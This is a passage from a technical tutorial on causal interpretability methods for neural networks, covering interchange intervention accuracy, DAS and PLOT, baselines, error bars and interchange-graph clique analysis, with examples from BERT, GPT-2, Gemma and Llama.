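Full DAS is slow because it trains a new rotation for every place that might hold the variable. PLOT searches for the variable without training anything by gradient descent. It swaps the activations at each candidate site between paired inputs and records how the output changes, then does the same for each variable of the high-level model. It matches variables to sites whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It can search in stages, first choosing a layer and then looking for directions inside it.

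On the equality task, PLOT scored 99.3% in about 4 seconds, and DAS scored 99.7% in about 3 minutes. On the colour questions, Chang and colleagues used PLOT to choose the layers and DAS to find the directions within them. This combination scored 87.5% in 25 minutes, while DAS on every layer scored 89.6% in about eight and a half hours. With PLOT's directions instead of DAS's, the score was 86.1%.

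DAS needs the high-level model's answer for every training pair, so someone has to write that model first. Muratore and Mathis remove this requirement by taking the expected answers from the network's own output. The experimenter only has to list the possible answers to each prompt and state how a swap should move probability among them.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a site $L$, a variable $V$ and a set $P$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$, the formula for IIA is

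$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L(b) \to L(s)}(b) = H_{V(b) \to V(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the network's answer after the swap and $H$ is the high-level model's answer after the corresponding change. The bracket equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. In theory $P$ contains every possible pair of inputs, but in practice it is nearly always a sample of them.

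A site that has nothing to do with the variable can have an IIA well above zero. We can use MoNLI to calculate how far above. Geiger and colleagues built it from 1,476 examples without "not" and 1,202 with it, and each group is split evenly between the two labels. The table shows how often four kinds of site would give the answer that INFER predicts for a swap of the word relation.

| What the site holds | Same negation, same relation | Same negation, different relation | Different negation, same relation | Different negation, different relation | All pairs |
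|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word relation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| nothing the network uses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| the final label | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |
| whether "not" is present | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An unused site is right only for the half of all pairs that have the same word relation.

A site that holds the final label always produces the source's label. If both inputs contain "not", or neither does, this is also what INFER predicts. If only one does, INFER predicts the opposite label and every swap fails. The share of pairs with the same negation status is

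$$\frac{1476^2 + 1202^2}{2678^2} \approx 50.5\%,$$

so the site scores 50.5% overall.

Scores between 50% and 100% also need care. If a site holds the relation for a share $r$ of the pairs and is unused for the rest, its IIA is $r + (1 - r)/2$, so a score of 75% means that the swap works as intended for only half the pairs. The overall score also doesn't distinguish the last three rows of the table, but the four columns do. Reporting IIA separately for each type of pair therefore reveals much more and takes no extra effort. An experimenter who used only examples without "not" would have only the first two columns, where a site holding the final label scores 100%.

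This problem also arises in work on larger models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier. One hypothesis was that the model retrieves the pronoun it has linked to that person's occupation, and another was that it repeats the most recent pronoun. In Gemma-2-9B, both reached an IIA of 100% on mixed data. Trinley and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can score equally well on such data because they often predict the same pronoun. On data designed to isolate the first mechanism, it scored only 52%.

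### Graded scores

IIA counts only the network's final choice, so it misses swaps that move the output in the right direction without changing that choice. Graded scores use the probabilities as well. Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio. If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct answers for the base and the source, $p$ is the network's probability before the swap and $p'$ its probability after it, the score is

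$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right).$$

Suppose the base is "The author near the senators", which the model should continue with "is", and the source has "authors", which requires "are". Before the swap, the model gives "is" a probability of 80% and "are" 5%, a ratio of 16 to 1. After the swap, the probabilities are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2 to 1. Because "is" is still more likely, the swap counts as a failure under IIA. But the log odds-ratio is $\log(16/2) = \log 8 \approx 2.1$, a substantial effect compared with the score of 0 that would mean no effect.

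Many papers report the logit difference instead. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The log odds-ratio is therefore how much the swap changes the logit difference.

To compare inputs on which the model is more or less confident, researchers often divide this change by the largest change they would expect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a recovery score. In terms of base and source, it is

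$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{swap}} - g_{\text{base}}}{g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}}},$$

where $g$ is the logit difference in favour of the source's answer. If the ordinary source run favours "are" by 16 to 1, the swap in the example has covered $\log 8 / \log 256$ of the distance, or 37.5%.

The recovery score becomes unstable when the two original runs are nearly alike, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore discards resampled results with a denominator smaller than 0.01. Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1, which keeps extreme cases from dominating the average but introduces a bias near the ends of that range. For example, recoveries of −20% and 20% average to zero, but the limit raises their average to 10%.

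Both formulas measure movement towards the source's answer, which swapping a site that holds the final answer would also produce. They suit CausalGym, where the two sentences differ in one feature that determines the answer, but they can't show whether the site holds that feature or the answer itself. For a hypothesis like X + Y, the experimenter should measure movement towards the answer the hypothesis predicts. In the swap from (6, 3, 5) into (1, 4, 2), that means comparing the predicted answer, 11, with the original answer, 7. Neither original run gives 11, so the upper reference point must come from a third input, such as (6, 3, 2).

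The choice of measure can change the result. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping parts of its hidden layer between images. In one test with many simultaneous swaps, the simplified and original networks agreed on 67% of labels. A measure based on how far their output probabilities diverged gave 58% for the same comparison. With fewer simultaneous swaps, the measures gave similar results.

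### Floors, ceilings and controls

The baselines for MoNLI follow from counting, but in most tasks the experimenter has to measure them. Wu and colleagues measured one by replacing the learned rotation with a random one of the same size. For the hypothesis that Alpaca checks both prices, IIA at the token after the amount fell from 83% to 53%, so accuracy depends on which subspace is swapped as well as its size.

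The ceiling is usually below 100% as well. If the network is right only 85% of the time, a high-level model that is always right will disagree with it even when the experimenter has found the correct site. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each score with both a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The table applies this to their four hypotheses about Alpaca, with its accuracy of 85% as the ceiling and their approximate floors.

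| What Alpaca might store | Best IIA | Floor | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | 50% | 1.14 |
| that, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | 50% | 1.03 |
| the midpoint between the prices | 70% | 60% | 0.40 |
| the price range as a single unit | 72% | 60% | 0.48 |

Before rescaling, the last two hypotheses look fairly successful, but the floor accounts for much of their score. The first two exceed 1 after rescaling, so task accuracy is only an approximate ceiling, because a swap can occasionally put the network into a state from which it answers better than usual. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca originally got wrong, IIA was still 71%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism on those inputs and narrowly misses the right answer.

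A random subspace shows the effect of an arbitrary swap, but DAS searches for a subspace that produces the desired outputs, so a fair control should search too. Arora and colleagues trained each method a second time with meaningless targets, replacing the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give". A singular subject has no natural connection to "dog", so success on this task reflects the power of the search. In the largest model they tested, the average log odds-ratio on the real tasks was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for directions taken from probes, and 0.01 for random directions. When they subtracted the effect on the meaningless task, DAS scored 2.48 and probes scored 3.79. Much of DAS's advantage came from its ability to steer the output towards whatever it was trained to produce.

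The other basic safeguard is to score the subspace on inputs that were not used to find it. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 pairs and tested on 100 others. Chang and colleagues used three sets, one to find candidate sites, one to choose settings such as the number of sites, and one for the reported score. The third set matters because choosing the best of many settings fits them to the second set. The experimenter should divide the inputs before forming pairs. Otherwise a test pair may be a new combination of two inputs to which the rotation has already been fitted.

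Wu and colleagues changed the task between training and testing. They trained a rotation on the price range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. It fell very little when they put irrelevant text before the instruction. These tests are stronger than testing on new pairs from the same template, but a subspace that passes them may still fail on new vocabulary.

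### Error bars

An IIA of 92% from 100 swaps is weaker evidence than the same figure from 10,000. Asiaee treats such scores as averages of numbers between 0 and 1, to which standard statistical results apply. If the experimenter draws $n$ pairs independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the measured score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,600 pairs. The formula is cautious, since it assumes the greatest possible variation in the results. For scores near 100%, where most swaps have the same result, methods that take the observed variation into account can give much narrower intervals. In Asiaee's experiments they needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to reach the same conclusion.

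Experimenters often check the score repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes the simple formula invalid. Asiaee gives a version that remains valid however often they check, but its margin after 1,000 pairs is 9.5 points. Testing many sites and reporting the best is also common, and it also makes the formula invalid. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of sites. With the 36 candidate sites for MoNLI, this increases the margin for 1,000 pairs per site from 4.3 to 6.0 points.

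The true score in these formulas is an average over a particular way of choosing pairs and swaps, and choosing them differently can give a very different average. One of Asiaee's simplified digit networks kept 256 of 512 hidden units. It agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. An error bar doesn't account for this difference, or for the possibility that the pairs can't distinguish between the rival explanations.

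The formulas also assume that the pairs are independent, but in swap experiments they often aren't. With 100 inputs, an experimenter can form 9,900 ordered pairs, but each input appears in 198 of them. Suppose the network uses the variable for 90% of all possible inputs, and a swap succeeds only if the network uses it for both inputs in the pair. The expected score is then about 81%. Treating the 9,900 pairs as independent gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 0.4 percentage points. But the score depends on how many of the 100 inputs the network uses the variable for. That number typically varies by 3 in either direction, which moves the score by about 5.4 points, so the standard error of 0.4 points is about 14 times too small.

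One remedy is to use each input only once, which leaves 50 independent pairs. Another is to resample inputs instead of pairs. The experimenter draws 100 inputs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score from all pairs of different inputs in the draw. After thousands of draws, the range of the middle 95% of scores is the interval.

Several papers from 2026 follow this principle. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pools 1.62 million trials that come from only 90 ordered pairs of ten positions. It reports one interval based on the trials and another that resamples the ten source positions, each together with all its pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* counts each matched pair of inputs once, however many times the experiment runs it, and gives no such interval when there is only one pair. How much the correction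 widens the interval depends on the data. In *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), which is about comparisons between AI agents, allowing for the reuse of systems across all pairs of 134 systems more than doubled the interval's width.

Resampling the inputs doesn't capture variation from the search itself. DAS starts from a random rotation and can settle on different subspaces in different runs. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report the best of three runs. Wu and colleagues argue that the aim is to find the best alignment that exists, and that a poor run may just have got stuck. That is reasonable for finding a site, but the best run will usually score higher than a typical one. Chang and colleagues report the average and spread over five or ten runs, and the spread can be large. One version of PLOT located the position of the correct option with an average IIA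 of 43% and a standard deviation of 34 points, so a single run could have made it look like a success or a complete failure.

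## Sorting inputs into groups that share a variable

An IIA of 70% means that 70% of swaps worked, but it doesn't show which ones failed. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis with this score is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The score isn't enough to tell, because very different patterns of failure produce it. The table shows three such patterns for 100 inputs, on a task with so many possible answers that a swap almost never succeeds by luck.

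| What the network does | IIA | Largest groups in which every swap works |
|---|---|---|
| uses the variable at this site for 84 inputs and not for the other 16 | 70% | 84 |
| stores the variable in one form for 82 inputs and in another for 18 | 70% | 82 and 18 |
| fails on a random 30% of swaps, whatever the inputs | 70% | about 9 |

The first hypothesis is right for most inputs. In the second case the network has the variable for all 100 inputs, but it can't be swapped between inputs from different groups. In the third case the hypothesis isn't reliable on any sizeable set of inputs. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to record the result for every pair and look for groups.

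### The interchange graph

An interchange graph has one node for each input, and an edge joins two inputs if the swap between them works in both directions. In the notation used for IIA, inputs $i$ and $j$ have an edge if

$$N_{L(i) \to L(j)}(i) = H_{V(i) \to V(j)}(i) \quad \text{and} \quad N_{L(j) \to L(i)}(j) = H_{V(j) \to V(i)}(j).$$

If the high-level model has several variables, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires both equations to hold for each of them.

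A hypothesis holds throughout a group of inputs when any member can serve as the source for any other. These groups are exactly the graph's cliques, meaning sets of nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. A chain of edges isn't enough, because input A can pass with B, and B with C, while A and C fail, as in an example below. If the hypothesis holds for every input, the whole graph is one clique.

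Building a graph of $n$ inputs takes $n(n-1)$ swaps, and no known method finds the largest clique quickly in every graph. Researchers therefore use greedy searches, which make the choice that looks best at each step and may miss a larger clique.

A clique can also be large without showing that its inputs share a variable. MoNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with and without "not", has 1,339 examples with a forward relation between the nouns and 1,339 with a reverse one. If BERT ignores the site, a swap never changes the output, which is the correct result when both examples have the same relation, so the examples with each relation form a clique of 1,339. Geiger and colleagues (2020) therefore accept a group only if it contains both relations.

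Even that doesn't rule out a site that holds the final label, because such a site would produce a clique of all 1,476 examples without "not", which includes both relations. A convincing group on MoNLI therefore also needs examples with and without "not".

### The first groups in BERT

Building the full graph for each of the 36 candidate sites in BERT would have taken Geiger and colleagues almost 300 million swaps. Instead, they ran a random sample of swaps at each site and chose the site whose partial graph showed the most clustering, which was the second noun's token in layer 3. They then ran about 7 million swaps at that site, one for every ordered pair of examples.

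The search starts with the whole graph. It first deletes examples that have fewer than a chosen number of edges on which the swap changed the output, until every remaining example has at least that many. It then repeatedly deletes the example with the fewest edges of any kind until only a clique is left. The search found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9% of the dataset.

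To judge whether luck could produce such groups, they imagined that every pair passes with probability one half. The expected number of cliques with $k$ members among $n$ examples is then

$$\binom{n}{k} \times 2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

The first factor counts the possible groups of size $k$, and the second is the chance that all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs in one of them pass. For $n = 2{,}678$, the expected number of cliques is several hundred for size 17, less than one for size 18, and about $10^{-11}$ for size 21, so a group of 98 is not due to chance. The assumed edge probability of $1/2$ overestimates these counts, because an edge needs two successful swaps, and random labels would produce both only a quarter of the time. For a different edge probability $p$, the second factor becomes $p^{k(k-1)/2}$. The figure of about 9 in the opening table uses $p = 0.7^2 = 0.49$.

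However, this calculation rules out only random outputs. A site that doesn't affect the output, or one that holds the label, produces cliques far larger than 98, and no calculation about chance can rule out either case.

The noun pairs in the largest group involve only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, so the group covers a coherent part of the vocabulary rather than a random sample. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT implements the algorithm at least partially. They warn that the small groups don't show that it fails to do so on other inputs, because they had tested only one site in full, BERT might keep the relation at different sites for different examples, whole vectors might be too coarse a unit, and a greedy search can miss the largest group. The concern about whole vectors looks justified, since the 2023 work with DAS later found a subspace where every swap on MoNLI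 agreed with the algorithm, at least for the pairs used in training.

A year later, in the study that introduced the example of adding three numbers, Geiger and colleagues made the size of the largest clique their main score. They used a harder dataset, MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference), with sentence pairs such as "every silly professor sells not every book" and "every silly professor sells not every chair". A known algorithm solves the task by working up a tree. It compares the two sentences word by word, then combines the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences.

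They tested one variable of the tree at a time, trying dozens of sites for each in a fine-tuned BERT and in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. BERT was right on 88% of the hardest test set and the LSTM on 46%. Each graph had 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, and so a million ordered pairs.

The largest clique contained 383 of the 1,000 examples, at one site in BERT's fourth layer. It was for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". For the other variables, BERT's largest cliques had between 55 and 214 members. The LSTM's cliques had at most 25 members, and its largest for the object phrase had 7. This fits the idea that BERT does better on the task because it has learned part of the tree.

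Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the group depended on the details of the hypothesis, in which the relation between the object phrases combines four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence. They tried 22 variants that left out one or two of these words or added another word from the sentences. All gave smaller cliques, from 88 to 372 examples. The variant with 372 adds the subject noun of the first sentence, and a difference of 11 examples in 1,000 is too small to reject this variant. Most variants gave much smaller cliques, which is better evidence that the choice of words matters.

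They counted a clique only if at least one swap in it should change the output. This excludes a completely unused site, but it is a weak requirement. In MQNLI the quantifiers can make a phrase irrelevant to the answer, so a group made up largely of such examples would pass with very few swaps that should change the output. The share of pairs in the group whose output should change would be worth reporting next to its size.

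### Different algorithms for different inputs

A few failed swaps can make an exact clique much smaller. Suppose a network uses a variable for all 100 inputs, but one pair in a hundred fails for some unrelated reason. The largest group with no failures then has only about 73 inputs. This is why Pîslar and colleagues consider the older test too rigid. Their method tolerates a chosen share of failed swaps and can assign different inputs to different algorithms.

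Their example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, swaps can replace X, Y or Z separately. By layer 11, only the total is left. In between, no single description fits well. X + Y scores better than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 processes the numbers from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not Z. But X + Y is still only partly accurate, which suggests that at a given layer the network has already added two of the numbers for some inputs and not for others.

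A combined model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. For example, it might have the network add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and compute the total in one step if X is larger. Each input activates only the variables of its assigned algorithm.

To find the assignment, Pîslar and colleagues build one graph per algorithm. An edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither, so the average weight within a group is the group's IIA. For each algorithm, the search takes the inputs in order of how well connected they are and adds them to a group as long as the group's IIA stays above a minimum set by the experimenter. The search assigns the largest group to its algorithm, then continues with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to a trivial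 model, which stores only the final answer and doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

This produces a trade-off between faithfulness, which is the IIA within the groups, and strength, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, while assigning them all to X + Y gives full strength but many swaps fail. In layer 7 of the network that adds numbers, combinations such as Z with Y + Z covered more inputs than either variable alone when the minimum faithfulness was 90% or higher. This advantage disappeared at 80%.

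The second task has 64 inputs. Each is a Boolean expression with two truth values, X and Y, joined by "and" or "or". X, Y and the whole expression may each have a "not" in front. GPT-2 could evaluate the part in brackets first and then apply the outer "not". It could also move the outer "not" inwards, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". In layer 10, a combination of two variables covered 88% of the inputs with no failed swaps. One variable was whether X has its own "not", and the other was the value of X after both its own "not" and the outer one. Neither alone covered half the inputs. Another combination, of X and X after its own "not", covered 75%, compared with 50% or less for single variables.

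The baseline for these percentages is a site that the network ignores. Even there, the 32 inputs in which X is true would form a perfect group, since no swap among them should change anything, and they make up 50% of the inputs. Half of the remaining 32 inputs have the same value of X after its own "not", which adds another perfect group of 16 and brings the total to 75%. The second combination therefore does no better than an unused site could. The 88% is more than two such groups can reach, so it is evidence of a mixture.

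A similar calculation explains why a minimum of 80% revealed nothing, with every variable and every combination covering all 64 inputs. The value of X after its own "not" differs in half of all pairs, and a change in it affects the result only half the time, because "false and Y" is false whatever Y is. The result should therefore change in only a quarter of pairs, so an ignored site would score 75% on the whole set.

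A combined model can also hardly do worse than its parts, because it has more freedom to fit the results. In these two tasks, the groups included every possible input, so no new inputs were left for testing the groups. For a larger task, the experimenter would want a rule for assigning new inputs to groups in advance.

### Four steps from a middling score to a rule

Li and colleagues turn this into a procedure with four steps:

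1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a site for the variable, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors. A site with a middling IIA is the interesting case.
3. Build the interchange graph and extract one or more dense groups. The remaining inputs form a group of their own.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, either from properties that a person has labelled or from the network's own activations.

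In the third step, they accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs have an edge. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keeps adding the input that leaves this percentage highest, and stops when any addition would bring the percentage below 98%. The largest group becomes the first group, and the search can start again on the remaining inputs.

The tolerance matters less because it allows for noise than because it can admit inputs that don't belong in the group. In a group of 100, one input that fails with all the others removes 99 of 4,950 edges, or 2%, so the search can include about one such input per hundred members. A high IIA inside a group isn't evidence that its members share a variable, since the search selected them for it. The evidence comes from what the members have in common and how well the classifier does on inputs not used in the search.

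Li and colleagues see two main limits. Someone has to supply the task and the first hypothesis, and nearly all their hypotheses have a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large group of inputs is left.

### A site that holds only part of the answer

Their first test uses a network whose task they designed themselves. GPT-2 small sees six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and has to say whether a formula about them is true. The formula has three conditions: $o_1$ is true if $t_2$ and $t_4$ differ, $o_2$ if $t_0$ and $t_5$ differ, and $o_3$ if $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the same. The answer is

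$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3,$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". After fine-tuning, the network was right 99.7% of the time. It had seen only inputs and answers, so it could equally have learned $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, which always has the same value.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a hypothesis that was too simple, that some site holds the answer $o_5$. DAS found such a site at the end of the prompt, as expected, but also found an earlier one in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%, which is well above chance but far from a match.

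Suppose this site holds only $o_3$, and let $o_4$ stand for $o_1 \land o_2$. We can then work out when a swap will seem to confirm that the site holds $o_5$.

| $o_4$ in the base | $o_4$ in the source | Predicted output if the site held $o_5$ | Output if the site holds $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | the source's $o_3$ | the source's $o_3$ |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | the source's $o_3$ |
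| true | false | the source's $o_3$ | true |

The first two rows always pass, and the last two pass only if $o_3$ is true in the source. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, $o_4$ is true for a quarter of the inputs and differs between the two inputs in three eighths of pairs. Half of those swaps fail, so the expected IIA is 13/16, or 81%, close to the 78% Li and colleagues measured.

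The table also contains an example of a chain that isn't a clique. Suppose $o_3$ and $o_4$ are both false in input A, only $o_3$ is true in B, and both are true in C. A and B pass because $o_4$ has the same value in both, and B and C pass because $o_3$ is true in both. But A and C fail, because copying from A into C should make the output false and it stays true.

In the ideal graph, the largest clique consists of the three quarters of inputs in which $o_4$ is false, and the search found this group, apart from some noise. Within the group, the answer always equals $o_3$, so a site that holds either variable passes every test for the other, and swaps within the group can't show which one the network stores. The failed swaps between groups can. When a source has $o_4$ true and $o_3$ false, its answer is "true", but the swap makes the base's output false, which indicates that the site holds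 $o_3$.

The remaining inputs, with $o_4$ true, also pass when swapped with each other, but their answer is always "true" whatever the site holds, so even an unused site would pass. Only the first group contains swaps that should change the output and do change it.

The split suggests that $o_4$ is a separate variable. Li and colleagues searched for it with DAS and found a nearly perfect site four tokens later in the same layer. This is the best evidence that the network computes $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, because the alternative formula doesn't require $o_4$.

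They then repeated the procedure on an earlier, imperfect site for $o_4$, in layer 5. In the group the search found, $o_1$ was always false, and they concluded that the site holds $o_1$. This evidence is weak on its own, since $o_4$ is also false whenever $o_1$ is, and no swap within that group should change anything. However, a separate search for $o_1$ led to the same site.

In the fourth step, one classifier used the true values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, and another used sparse autoencoder features from the site. Both could predict the groups of new inputs, and they largely agreed.

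### Positions in a list

In the logic task, the experimenters knew which formulas the network could have learned. Their second test examines a behaviour that a language model learned on its own. Gemma-2-2B reads a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question like "Who filled a cup?". One hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right statement and then retrieves the name from that position. If so, swapping the activation at the last token should make the model retrieve a name from the base's list, at the position the right statement had in the source's list.

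Li and colleagues built a graph of 512 correctly answered prompts by swapping whole vectors in layer 15. Only 24% of the pairs had an edge. The dense group consisted mostly of questions about the first three and last statements, while questions about the fourth through ninth fell outside it. If all ten positions are equally common, pairs within the dense group make up about 16% of all pairs and so account for most of the edges.

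For new prompts, a classifier given only the statement's position selected a group with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. One that used sparse autoencoder features selected a group with an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. Density is lower than IIA because an edge requires two successful swaps, and $0.9^2$ is 0.81. The higher scores with internal features suggest that prompts about the same position still differ in how much the model relies on position. A fair comparison also needs the share of prompts each classifier accepts, because one that accepts fewer prompts can more easily reach high scores.

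Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found this pattern in *Mixing Mechanisms* by plotting the results position by position. They had also worked out what the model does in the middle of the list. They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism retrieves an item by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism looks for the statement that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

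The experiment uses pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the base prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the last token's vector from the source into the base, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

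| What the copied vector contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the position of the statement (second) | jam |
| the word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| nothing the model uses | tea |

In a list of 20 statements, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from statements close to the predicted position, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The rest followed the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and found it in every task.

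The order of the words determines which of the other two mechanisms takes over. If the question is "What does Tim love?", the model can find the statement that contains "Tim" and retrieve what follows. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about the later word "tea". Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea" and retrieves it when processing the question.

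The answer "pie" in the table is ambiguous because the vector might contain either the finished answer or a pointer to it. To tell which, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the base. If the vector contained the finished answer, the model would answer "cod" after the swap, but a pointer would have nothing in the base to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when they swapped the vector at the chosen layer. It did when they made the swap one layer later, so by then it had replaced the pointer with the word.

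They combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score $Y_i$ that the model gives to the item in statement $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the statements the three mechanisms lead to. The first term is a bell curve around the predicted position, and its width $\sigma$ grows towards the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single statement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to some of the swap results from Gemma-2-2B and compared the predicted probabilities with the model's on the rest, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The formula averaged 0.95. A hypothesis with only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all statements as equally likely.

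The same three mechanisms operate throughout the list, and only their relative strength varies, so the two groups in the graph should not be read as two kinds of input with two algorithms. The boundary falls between the third and fourth statements because the positional signal is no longer strong enough there to outweigh the others nearly every time. A different density threshold could move this boundary.

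The boundary also depends on the range of prompts. Earlier studies of lists with two or three statements found strong evidence for a purely positional mechanism, because lists this short have almost no middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the statements, the positional information almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first statement. A rule that accepts the first three positions would then select the wrong prompts. A classifier that works on new prompts of the same kind may therefore fail on longer ones.

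### Cities and their languages

Li and colleagues' third test shows how a group of inputs can look convincing when the variable has only one value within it. Llama-3.1-8B completes prompts such as "People in Paris speak". The hypothesis is that a subspace at the last token of the city's name holds the language. Copying that subspace from a San Francisco prompt to a Paris prompt should change the answer to English but leave other facts about Paris, such as its continent or time zone, unchanged. To find a subspace that meets both demands, they trained a version of DAS on all these attributes at once. On new pairs, the subspace's IIA for language was only 14.3%.

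About 10% of the pairs in the graph had an edge. The search extracted one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities remained in a mixed group with a very low score. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. They think the training isolated language from the other attributes only by reducing it to a few coarse clusters, which keep cities with the same language interchangeable.

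The 98% supports even less than this. Swapping activations between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", but so would swapping an unused subspace. An unused subspace would therefore produce a graph with one clique for each language, and the search would find the most common languages first. The density could easily be the same too. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, those two cliques alone would contain about 10% of all pairs. Neither group would count under the rule that Geiger and colleagues adopted in 2020, because the variable has only one value in each.

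A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features assigned new cities to the three groups with 90% accuracy. Like a probe, it shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the subspace affects the answer. Swapping the subspace between groups would test whether it does. If copying the subspace from Madrid to San Francisco leaves the answer at "English", the model probably doesn't rely on the subspace for language. If the answer changes to something other than "Spanish", the model uses the subspace, but the subspace doesn't encode language in a form that the two cities share.

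## Testing whether different kinds of input use the same mechanism

The last section used swap results to form the groups. Often, though, a researcher already has groups in mind, such as questions and relative clauses, or common and rare words, and wants to know whether the network handles them in the same way. Researchers usually find the variable on one kind of input and then test it on another.

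### What to carry from one kind of input to the other

Researchers can run this test in several ways, some stricter than others. One is to learn a direction with DAS on inputs of kind A, then use that direction for swaps between two inputs of kind B. Another is to copy activations from an input of kind A into one of kind B. A third is to make swaps within each kind separately and compare where they have an effect.

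Suppose a network stores a yes/no variable along the same direction for two kinds of input, but uses 0 for "no" and 5 for "yes" in kind A, and 10 for "no" and 15 for "yes" in kind B. A direction learned on A also works for swaps within B, because swapping along it changes 10 to 15. Copying "yes" from A into B would insert a 5, which later layers may not treat as "yes". Direct copying is therefore a stricter test than reusing the direction of whether both kinds store the variable in the same form. Comparing places is the least strict test, since the same attention head could carry different information for A and B.

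All three need controls. A direction that makes one output word more likely will seem to transfer to any input with the same possible answers. A direction that carries any information from an early word to a later one may transfer to any input where those words are the same distance apart. A good control input has the same output words or the same distance as the inputs being tested, but doesn't use the same mechanism.

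### Seven English constructions with a gap

In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it, because "who" at the start of the clause fills that role. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Many English constructions have this structure, and most linguistic theories treat them as related. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models also treat them as related.

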